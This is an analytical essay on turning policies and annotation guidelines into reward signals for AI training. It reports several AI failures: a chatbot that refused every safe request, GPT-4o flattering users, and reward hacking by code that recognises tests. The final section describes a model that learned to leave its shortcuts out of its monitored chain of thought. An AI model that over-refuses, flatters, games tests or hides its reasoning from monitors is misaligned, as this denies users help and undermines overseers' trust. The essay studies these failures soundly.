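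The food-and-water study later supplied some evidence about real designers, which these simulations couldn't provide because no people wrote rewards for them. Many of the participants' rewards worked in the easy layout and failed in the hard one, which supports trusting a reward only in settings like those its designer considered. But the method assumes that designers make scattered errors, and most participants had the same mistaken idea of what a reward is. The method also recovers only the designer's own intent. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, describes the true reward as something the designer "knows implicitly". An engineer who never heard that customers want warnings doesn't know it even implicitly, so the method couldn't infer it from the engineer's formula.

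### When a language model writes the formula

Language models can now write reward functions from a description in plain English. Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, argue that this is making hand-written rewards obsolete. Their main evidence is Eureka, a 2023 system in which GPT-4 wrote reward code and revised it using statistics from training. Its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robotics tasks. Su and colleagues call turning intent into numbers "lossy and error-prone" and suggest bypassing it, but Eureka still turns intent into a numerical formula, which a model writes instead of an engineer. They also acknowledge that models may write quite different rewards from the same words.

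Engineers can easily automate a check of whether a robot completed a task, but it is harder to check whether the robot did it the way someone asked. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*. Their instructions for a simulated humanoid were to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. When trained with Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package to the goal, which counted as success.

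Their own system has GPT-5 write the reward, look at images of the trained robot and revise the code. In one run, the humanoid leaned its torso against the package and pushed. GPT-5 classified this as a failure and changed the formula so that moving the package forward earned points only while both hands were touching it. This requirement was GPT-5's own addition, though probably a good guess. The instruction for this run never mentioned hands, and a humanoid leaning on a package does maintain contact with it.

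To score how well a robot followed instructions, Lee and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1, rate videos on a five-point scale, which they converted to a range from 0 to 1. Across four humanoid tasks, their system averaged 0.70, Eureka 0.47 and the benchmark's human-written rewards 0.25. The comparison puts the human-written rewards at a disadvantage, because they were written for a benchmark without text instructions, which Lee and colleagues added themselves. They report no human ratings of the videos, so the score would not reveal an instruction that both models misread in the same way.

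Some instructions don't fit the usual kind of reward function, which depends only on the current situation and action. Such a reward can't favor sweeping before mopping, for example, unless the description of the situation records what the robot did earlier. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) have a language model write two rewards, one for choosing the next subtask based on the previous one and another for how to carry it out. They prove that this pair can express preferences that a single reward of the usual kind can't. In their experiments, which included human participants, agents trained this way followed instructions more closely.

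In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) started from reward functions that other researchers had already written, so they needed no judge. They had Gemini 3 write its own version, then checked whether both formulas ranked 500 simulated histories in the same order. In one test, the original formula prioritized a diabetes patient's health. When Gemini was given no description of that goal, its formula had an average rank correlation of 0.16 with the original. The average was 0.27 with a realistic description and 0.21 with a highly detailed one that another model wrote while looking at the original code. With only three runs of each, these differences could easily be due to chance.

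Descriptions helped much more in some other tests. A realistic description gave a correlation of 0.94 for a highway formula that rewarded only average speed, but 0.27 for one that also rewarded safe distances. Perhaps the descriptions conveyed which factors mattered but not their relative weights, although Gemini did well on an insulin formula that combined cost with the risk of death.

Asking about trade-offs directly often worked better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of imagined outcomes, such as fewer critical cases under a long lockdown or more cases under a looser one, and computed the weights from its choices. With the same realistic description, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.85 for the diabetes goal but fell for the highway formula with safe distances. The model answered on behalf of a stakeholder throughout. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave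 open whether real stakeholders could judge such pairs, some of which describe physically impossible outcomes.

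## From policy to annotation instructions to labels

In RLHF, the reward comes from people's judgments instead of a formula, so someone has to tell those people what to look for. OpenAI had trouble with this step in one of its first attempts, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The team trained GPT-2, an early language model, to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, and to continue fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Freelancers working through the labeling company Scale AI saw four outputs at a time and picked the best.

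The researchers gave Scale short written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves. According to the instructions, a good summary of a Reddit post was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. A bad one included information that wasn't in the post. Two researchers later judged a sample of the comparisons that labelers had judged. For Reddit summaries, the two researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time, but a researcher and a labeler agreed only 38% of the time. Random choices would have agreed 25% of the time. For cheerful continuations, the figures were 62% and 44%.

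The resulting model mostly copied, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. This is partly because the researchers had instructed labelers to penalize made-up information but not copying, and a copied sentence usually stays true. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, they found 26 accurate ones from the copying model and only 8 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries.

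Ziegler and colleagues did not think this explained why labelers preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. They suspected that some labelers were mainly checking for copying, because checking whether a sentence appears in a post is faster than judging whether a paraphrase is fair. Scale's quality control did not catch this. Scale had taught the task to a small group of trusted labelers, and it tested the freelancers on comparisons where several of that group agreed. Such a test removes freelancers who disagree with the trusted group, even when the freelancers have understood the task and the trusted group has not.

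### Closer contact with labelers

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes what OpenAI changed from the year before. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few hired labelers, then drafted instructions for everyone else. New labelers went through paid training, where they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers preferred and why. After that, they could ask questions in a shared chat room, during office hours or on video calls. The researchers kept labelers who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and fired the weakest.

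They also had labelers read each summary and write down their interpretation of it before seeing the post. Someone who has just read the post knows what an ambiguous summary is meant to say and may not notice that it is ambiguous.

Labelers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These percentages can't be compared directly with those from 2019, because people now chose between two summaries instead of four, and random choices would match half the time. A rough correction is to ask how far agreement got from chance toward perfection:

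$$\frac{\text{agreement} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

| Task | Who is compared | Agreement | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful continuations, 2019 | Two researchers | 62% | 25% | 0.49 |
| | Researcher and labeler | 44% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | Two researchers | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |
| | Researcher and labeler | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Two researchers | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
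| | Researcher and labeler | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |

On this measure, researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both years, while agreement between researchers and labelers tripled for Reddit summaries. The size of that change is uncertain because different models wrote the summaries in the two studies, and the later figures leave out comparisons where either person had no preference. The gap between 77% and 73% is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that labelers understood the researchers better than the researchers understood each other.

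Labelers learned only part of the task from the written instructions. The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, from essence to style. But they gave no firm rules for trading one quality against another, which labelers were supposed to learn "through practice and feedback". A new contractor who received only the document would probably have made different choices. Stiennon and colleagues also made their own taste the official standard by defining the task as producing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". A high agreement rate therefore shows that labelers had learned what the researchers liked, which might not be what Reddit's users would want.

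The researchers' expectations could also be wrong. In 2019, labelers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary 89% of the time, which looked like further evidence of careless labeling. When labelers in the later study showed the same preference, Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases where it was strong and mostly agreed with the labelers. In 13 of them, the human-written summary omitted a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. News sites had probably written these summaries as highlights for readers who had already seen the headline.

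Other developers have not always reached such high agreement. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) cites a 2022 paper in which Anthropic reported poor average agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers. Anthropic also found that a worker's agreement with researchers did not reliably predict the quality of the conversations.

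Gooding and Mansoor's experiment suggests that a developer shouldn't keep only the comparisons on which everyone agrees. They trained four reward models, each on 2,000 comparisons from the data of Stiennon and colleagues. The one trained on a mixture of high and low agreement was best at predicting labelers' choices in new comparisons, and the one trained only on low agreement was worst. Scores from the mixed-agreement model also had a rank correlation of 0.74 with experts' ratings of relevance, against 0.51 for the high-agreement model. For factual consistency, the high-agreement model did better, at 0.75 against 0.35. Perhaps people agree more readily that a summary is false than on which parts of a post matter. With only one model per dataset, chance may account for some of these differences.

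### From a policy to a scoring rule

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) explains how researchers at OpenAI write instructions for labeling safety data. They start with a content policy, which sorts users' requests into categories, and a behavior policy, which assigns each category a type of response. The model should comply with some requests, refuse some briefly, and refuse others with more care, for example by acknowledging the feelings of someone who asks about methods of self-harm.

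The researchers then turn the policy into instructions for scoring responses. Under a simplified rule for requests that the model should refuse briefly, a response gets 7 points if it contains a short apology and says that the model can't help. The annotator deducts a point for each fault, such as judgmental language, and gives 1 point to any response with disallowed content. The researchers usually add examples to the instructions.

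This rule weights faults in a way that the behavior policy may not have specified. Each fault lowers the score by one point, so a refusal that insults the user's morals scores the same as one with a milder flaw. A policy team that considers insults much worse would have to notice the equal weighting in the scoring arithmetic.

The instructions can also leave out something that seems too obvious to mention. In one of OpenAI's experiments, annotators ranked responses to users who had brought up self-harm, and some favored responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions. Mu and colleagues give this as an example of what happens when instructions are underspecified and annotators have to rely on their own biases. The annotators may well have thought they were choosing the most helpful answer. If they had all favored the US number, a high agreement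 rate would have hidden the problem.

Fixing such a mistake often means relabeling the data or collecting more, which is slow and expensive. This is one reason Mu and colleagues used an AI grader for much of the judging. Another is that their human-labeled data had taught a model to refuse harmless requests.

A team's chance of catching a gap like this early depends partly on when it writes its guidelines. *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels* (2021), a study of labeling teams that included domain experts, found three patterns, as summarized in *Measurement as Bricolage*. Teams with a principled design specify the guidelines before anyone starts labeling, those with an iterative design refine them during labeling, and those with an improvisational design treat labeling as open-ended exploration.

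A principled team would have avoided the hotline problem only if somebody had thought of users abroad beforehand. An iterative team could add a rule after reading the first batch, but the labels in that batch would still follow the old version. Improvising may suit people who don't yet know what categories they need, like the team that sorted Brazilian citizens' proposals. However, outsiders may later struggle to tell what a label meant.

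Labelers' standards can also change while the document stays the same, which Stiennon and colleagues call "labeler drift". To detect it, they included comparisons between the same two sources of summaries in most batches and checked whether labelers' preference between the sources changed. The preference stayed fairly constant.

### Asking for an opinion or a ruling

Annotation guidelines can have annotators record their own views or apply someone else's. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these descriptive and prescriptive annotation and argue that every project should openly choose one. Descriptive labels, like survey responses, help researchers study how beliefs about hate speech differ. A social media company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels.

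Röttger and colleagues tested the difference by randomly assigning 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and having each annotator label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Further guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
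| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Like the formula above, Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance, but it estimates chance from how often people used each label. The annotators with only a short definition agreed no more than those who gave their personal opinion, and the two groups tended to disagree about the same posts. Asking people to apply criteria evidently has little effect unless they also get the criteria in detail. However, the experiment measured only whether annotators agreed with one another, not whether the guidelines were right.

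Both approaches have practical limits. Nobody can write a rule for every post, even in guidelines as long as the 300-page set for Facebook moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021. Dozens or even hundreds of people may have to judge each example for descriptive labels to represent a population. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite recruited 641 annotators but had them label only 15 examples.

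Datasets are harder to interpret when their creators never chose between collecting labelers' own opinions and having them all apply one view. OpenAI's 2019 instructions asked labelers to pick a summary that was "useful and a good summary in general", which invites an opinion. Yet the researchers measured label quality by agreement with the researchers' own choices, as if there were a correct answer. Röttger and colleagues call such a mixture an "undesirable middle ground", because the labels neither show the range of people's beliefs nor apply one belief consistently.

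### Examples that contradict the policy

Long guidelines usually contain worked examples, and an annotator with a difficult case may rely more on the closest example than on the general rule. In August 2025, Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. According to the report, which Global News also published as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the document described what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

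Some of the examples were so specific that an annotator could hardly misapply them. When a user requested a sexualized picture of the singer Taylor Swift, the document suggested showing her holding an enormous fish instead. But it also said it was acceptable for a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", and it gave sample lines. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed these passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited content that sexualized children.

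If Stone is right, Meta had a sound policy, but several departments had approved a guideline that contradicted it. Contractors who followed the examples would have labeled such conversations acceptable.

The document also stated that acceptable outputs were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so it described the minimum Meta would tolerate. Annotators who can only mark a response acceptable or unacceptable cannot record that the company would rather not see it, and training a model on those labels alone would not teach it to avoid such responses.

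The examples may also have reflected what some people at Meta wanted. They forbade language that presented children under 13 as sexually desirable, so whoever wrote them had apparently thought about where to draw the line. A later Reuters story, published by Aaj News as *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), describes internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general filed in a lawsuit against the company. The messages show that safety staff objected in early 2024 to chatbots that played underage characters in romances with adults. According to a meeting summary from that February, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed". According to another message from that month, he thought Meta should block sexually explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers.

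Meta says the attorney general cherry-picked the documents, and none of the cited messages are by Zuckerberg. But the documents do suggest that Meta's staff and leaders disagreed about the rules while developing these chatbots. The offending examples could have been a mistake in writing up an agreed policy, a compromise, or an accurate record of a decision that Meta later disowned. Neither news report establishes which it was, or whether any particular model learned from those passages.

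Meta has since revised the guidelines. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* reports that Business Insider obtained the version contractors were using after the scandal. It again sorts content into "acceptable" and "unacceptable". In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI companions until it had a new version of them.

### Why annotators may not object

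Annotators read more examples than anyone else on a project and may be the first to notice that a guideline is wrong, but they have reasons to keep quiet. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on data annotation published between 2020 and 2025. They conclude that workers with insecure jobs often comply with the requester rather than give their honest opinion, to avoid losing money. Requesters also tend to choose annotators for speed, past accuracy and agreement with others. An annotator who penalized the US hotline number could look inaccurate if most colleagues had rewarded it.

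Many annotators now check labels that a model has suggested instead of writing their own. Munir and colleagues report that people are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to disagree. Agreement among annotators may then rise simply because they all accepted the same suggestion. The review interprets other people's studies and openly argues for preserving disagreement, so it is better evidence that these problems recur than of how common they are in commercial labeling.

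OpenAI's labelers in 2020 had better conditions than many. They earned an hourly wage rather than a fee per comparison, and they could use the labeling website to raise concerns about a question. But their jobs depended partly on agreeing with the researchers, so an agreement rate of 77% could mean that they had come to share the researchers' view of a good summary, or that they had learned to predict it while privately disagreeing.

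Machine-learning researchers call the labels in a dataset "ground truth" and treat them as the correct answers. *Discipline and Label* (2024) points out that these labels often reflect the views of a particular group of domain experts and developers, who pass their definitions on to data workers. *Position* (2026) adds that budgets and deadlines influence how people label, for instance when a team uses Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

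The engineer who trains the model usually sees little of this history. According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), annotators generally don't record which guideline they relied on for each example, so nobody can later trace a label back to a rule. The paper proposes that annotators record this.

### What a disagreement means

Röttger and colleagues write that when annotators disagree under prescriptive guidelines, either the annotators misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. A majority vote can correct the occasional misapplied rule, but if the guidelines don't settle the question, it lets annotators set policy without being asked to.

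In an example from Stiennon and colleagues, seven labelers compared two summaries of a Reddit post. The post's writer, whose mother had left years before, was afraid of crying while shopping for a wedding dress with a future mother-in-law and also worried about the bridal party. One summary mentioned both worries but claimed that the writer had doubts about trying on dresses, which the post did not say. The other was accurate but covered only the fear of crying and offending the mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one.

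Neither group had clearly made a mistake. The instructions ranked essence above accuracy but left the trade-off open, so someone at OpenAI would have had to decide how much inaccuracy was acceptable in a summary that conveys the gist. Most of the data could not have revealed that this decision was needed, because the researchers usually collected only one label per comparison.

A reward model can turn such a split into a preference. If labelers chose the broader summary four times out of seven in many similar cases, the reward model would learn to score broader summaries about 0.29 points higher under the rule RLHF uses to turn choices into scores. Reinforcement learning would then favor broad summaries over accurate ones when the two were otherwise equal, even though the labelers were almost evenly divided.

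Labelers can split evenly because two options are about equally good, even when the policy isn't undecided. Gooding and Mansoor show two summaries of a post about a road trip that received 11 votes each. In both, the writer asks whether to revisit places from childhood or go somewhere new, so the labelers had little reason to prefer either summary. The vote count looks much like the one for the wedding post, and you have to read the summaries to see that the choice hardly matters.

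Annotators may also disagree because their experiences differ. Munir and colleagues cite research on street safety in the Global South, where men miss risks that women experience. A man who calls a street safe and a woman who calls it unsafe may both be right about their own experience. If most of the annotators are men, a majority vote will label the street safe. The team has to decide whose safety the label should describe, because adding annotators or training them better won't settle that question.

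Teams could sort many of these cases by asking each annotator which rule they applied, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* recommends. If one annotator overlooked a rule that clearly covers the case, that annotator made an error. If both cite the same rule but read it differently, the rule needs clearer wording. If they cite rules that conflict, or can't find one that applies, the question should go back to whoever is responsible for the policy.

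Letting annotators talk to each other also helps, but it can hide gaps in the policy. OpenAI's researchers agreed on 65% to 80% of comparisons when they worked separately, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% after discussing them. Some of that improvement probably came from noticing details that one of them had missed. But two people who talk until they agree that gist matters more than accuracy have also made a rule. Unless they write it down and show it to the people responsible for the policy, the next labeler will have to guess which matters more.

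## From labels to the reward used in training

Sound instructions and accurate labels can still produce the wrong reward. Engineers also decide how many examples of each kind to include, how much weight to give each reward, and which parts of a model's output each reward should apply to. These choices look like technical details, so the people who wrote the policy may never hear about them.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

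The rule that RLHF uses to turn two scores into a predicted choice is called the Bradley-Terry model. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952. Training looks for the scores that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, which it does by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^{-})-r_\theta(x_i,y_i^{+})\right)}$$

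$\theta$ is the reward model's adjustable numbers, and $N$ is the number of comparisons. In comparison $i$, the labeler saw the prompt $x_i$ and preferred response $y_i^{+}$ to response $y_i^{-}$, and $r_\theta$ is the score the model gives each response. The fraction is the probability the model assigned to the labeler's choice. A comparison adds 0.13 to the sum if the model scores the preferred response two points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores it two points lower, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

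The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. If a certain kind of bad response never appears in the comparisons, they don't directly lower its score, even if the policy team dislikes it.

The formula also ignores how much better one response is than the other. Mu and colleagues turned their annotators' ratings, from 1 to 7, into comparisons, which keep the order of the ratings but not the size of the gaps between them. A perfect refusal's win over a long-winded refusal rated 6 therefore counts as much as its win over disallowed content rated 1.

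Since every comparison counts equally, whoever assembles the dataset also sets priorities among the instructions. An instruction that applies to a thousand comparisons will influence the reward model more than one that applies to ten, even if the policy team considers the second more important.

### A chatbot that refused every safe request

Mu and colleagues ran into this problem at OpenAI while collecting human labels to compare with their method, in which an AI grader applies the written rules. Their annotators knew the company's content and behavior policies and had been labeling similar prompts for several months. For each prompt, an annotator collected four responses from a model, rated them, and picked or wrote an ideal one. The annotators were instructed to collect diverse responses, with ratings as spread out as possible.

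Some of the prompts were requests that the model should refuse. Others were safe requests on sensitive subjects that it should answer, such as summarizing a historical event or deciding whether a text is hateful. A bad response to a safe request might be wrong, vague or rude, or it might be a needless refusal. The instructions didn't say how often the set of responses to a safe request should include a refusal, and only a third of the sets did.

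Refusals therefore appeared as good examples three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. By the human labels, OpenAI's training set had 2,679 prompts that called for a plain refusal and the same number that called for an answer, which helps explain the ratio. If every prompt that called for a refusal supplied a good one, and a third of the prompts that called for an answer supplied a bad refusal, there would be three good refusals for each bad one.

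After the first round of reinforcement learning, the chatbot refused every safe prompt in the researchers' test set. It also got a perfect safety score, because a model that refuses everything never produces disallowed content. Yet only 1% of the reward model's training data was safety data. The other 99% compared responses to ordinary requests on helpfulness alone.

A deliberately simplified reward model shows how so little data can matter so much. Suppose the model can notice only one thing about a response, whether it is a refusal. It gives every refusal the score $w$ and everything else zero. If refusals win a share $q$ of their comparisons with other responses, the average loss on those comparisons is

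$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -q\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-w}} - (1-q)\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{w}}$$

This is lowest when the predicted probability that a refusal wins equals the share that refusals did win, which gives

$$w = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If refusals win 75% of the time, $w = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. The fitted model then scores a refusal 1.1 points higher regardless of what the user asked, even if every label was correct.

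In the helpfulness data, a comparison between two ordinary answers compares zero with zero, so it adds the same amount to the loss whatever $w$ is. Adding a million such comparisons would leave $w$ at 1.1. The real helpfulness data may have included a few refusals, but if they were rare, the size of the dataset gave little protection.

This simplified model can't represent the policy because the request isn't one of its inputs. With equal numbers of good and bad refusals, $w$ would be zero and refusing would have no effect on the reward. A real reward model takes the request as input, so it can learn to favor refusals in one case and penalize them in the other. Apparently its training data had too few bad refusals for it to learn this contrast well.

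The real reward model also made a smaller error than the simplified one. Mu and colleagues found that, on safe prompts, it scored refusals almost the same as helpful answers on average, rather than 1.1 points higher. They say this made it easier for the chatbot to "reward hack", meaning to earn a high score without doing what the designers wanted.

They don't explain how a near tie led to a refusal every time, but one explanation is that refusing was a precaution that carried little penalty. Suppose that refusing an unsafe request earns two points more than answering it, while refusing a safe request earns a tenth of a point less. If the chatbot can't be sure which kind it has, refusing has the higher expected reward whenever the chance that the request is unsafe exceeds about 5%. These numbers are invented, but any reward that barely penalizes needless refusals will have a low threshold.

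The researchers repaired the mix without relabeling the data. They compiled a list of about 50 refusals and, for every safe prompt, replaced one of the less-than-ideal responses with a refusal from the list. A chatbot trained with the new reward model no longer refused everything, but it was still much more cautious than the policy required. In a human evaluation, it refused about 15% of safe prompts, while a chatbot trained without any safety data refused about 2%.

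A routine accuracy test of the reward model could easily have missed the fault. Engineers usually set aside some of the comparisons for testing, and those would have had the same three-to-one imbalance. The simplified model above would predict 75% of the choices involving refusals correctly by scoring the refusal higher every time. Mu and colleagues found the problem only after reinforcement learning had finished, and they note that this often happens.

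The mix matters again during reinforcement learning, because somebody has to choose the prompts that the chatbot practices on. In experiments with their own method, Mu and colleagues varied the ratio of prompts the chatbot should refuse to prompts it should answer, and found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal (refusing requests that the policy says to answer). They also found that the chatbot was bad at the gentler refusals that the policy required for people who mentioned self-harm. Such prompts were only about a quarter as common as safe ones. When the researchers raised their number to roughly match the safe prompts, without changing the policy, the style of these refusals improved and the other safety results did not suffer.

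### Too much weight on a thumbs-up

Developers often train on several rewards at once, and the balance between them can change even if each one stays the same. This seems to have happened in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the episode, describes the default personality the company wanted for ChatGPT as useful, supportive and respectful of different values. OpenAI's behavior policy also explicitly discourages sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Being supportive can easily turn into flattery, so OpenAI has to balance the two aims.

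A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the company rewards answers for being correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its policy and liked by users. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this reward and the update's other changes, which included better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

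Several changes to training can each look harmless alone but cause a problem together. In an invented example, a user shows ChatGPT a bad business plan, and a candid answer earns one point more reward than a flattering one. Three changes to training each reduce that lead by 0.4 points. An engineer who tests any one of them alone will find the candid answer still ahead by 0.6 points, but with all three in place, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before it combines them, and each of the April changes had looked beneficial. It also tests the combined model, so it had a chance to notice their combined effect.

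The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good, but none of its pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. That test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Because training had just pushed the model toward answers that attract a thumbs-up, it was likely to do well on a test that counted the same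 clicks.

Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on its numbers rather than the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI's diagnosis is plausible but tentative. The company calls it an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed the thumbs reward and kept the other changes. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The reward recorded users' first reactions, which can differ from their considered opinions. For example, a user whom ChatGPT has just encouraged to quit a job may well click the thumbs-up before experiencing the consequences. So although people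 evidently liked the agreeable answers, this doesn't show that the reward measured what they wanted.

### A nerdy personality that liked goblins

OpenAI's next published case began with an option for users to choose ChatGPT's personality. For the "Nerdy" personality, the company told the model to be a playful and wise mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. The published parts of these instructions don't mention mythical creatures.

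During training, OpenAI used a reward designed to encourage this personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports an audit that compared answers to the same problems with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward tended to score answers with these words higher. This percentage doesn't show how much higher the scores were, and OpenAI doesn't explain why the reward favored these words. But even a small advantage can lead a model to use the words habitually after many rounds of reinforcement learning.

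The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The playful instructions could account for part of the difference, so the audit is better evidence against the reward than these percentages are.

During training, mentions of goblins also rose in responses without the Nerdy instructions, where the reward never applied, and by nearly the same proportion as in responses with them. OpenAI concludes that the model carried the habit over. It adds that the habit could reinforce itself, because developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for further training, and a model that has begun to mention goblins may end up imitating those mentions. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the imitation data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though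 most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

The model mentioned goblins in Nerdy responses because the reward favored them, so the fault there was in the reward. Its use of goblins in other responses was closer to goal misgeneralization, because it had generalized too broadly from a reward that covered only the Nerdy personality. But once OpenAI included goblin-filled answers in the data that the next model was trained to imitate, mentioning goblins became part of the training objective for those other responses too. A mistake can therefore start as bad generalization in one model and become a faulty objective for the next.

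OpenAI saw no drop in test results that would have revealed the problem. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company started looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few outputs asked for those words to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the release and its use of "gremlin" 52%, but the increases didn't look alarming at the time. OpenAI began the investigation that found the cause only after an even bigger increase with GPT-5.4. Researchers then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs from training, and the Nerdy reward stood out.

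OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never released it with that personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

Mentions of goblins are easy to count. If a reward for a confident style taught a model to overstate its evidence slightly, the problem would be harder to detect, because no single word would reveal it and users might be less inclined to complain.

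### Rewards that depend on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they give an answer. Developers read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. The CoT is more useful for this if training hasn't rewarded or penalized its contents, so several developers try to keep it out of the reward.

The danger is clearest with reward hacking, or taking shortcuts. For example, a model asked to fix a program might write code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers. Penalizing such shortcuts makes sense, but it can backfire if the grader that applies the penalty also sees the model's reasoning.

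A model can avoid a penalty for shortcuts by still taking them but no longer writing about them. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, an honest attempt averages 0.6, and the penalty is 0.5 whenever the grader notices a shortcut. A model that discusses its shortcut openly gets 0.5, which is less than an honest attempt averages. But if the grader notices shortcuts mainly because the reasoning mentions them, a model that doesn't mention its shortcut keeps the full point. Training with the penalty then leads the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, even though the penalty is worded exactly as the engineers intended.

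Google examined a small existing training run to estimate how training affects a model's reasoning, according to a passage from its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was not part of any released model. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

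These percentages are shares of the shortcuts, not of all tasks, so the number of silent shortcuts rose even faster than their share. If the 26% increase fairly measures the growth in shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to about 46, roughly four times as many, while those the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Disclosure therefore fell far less than the 61% drop in hacking terms suggests, perhaps because the model still described many shortcuts but in blander language.

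Google also had a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. It is weaker evidence that this training caused the extra shortcuts, because the quoted comparison covers only what the model wrote about hacking. Models often find more shortcuts as training goes on, so this one might have found them even if the grader had never seen its reasoning.

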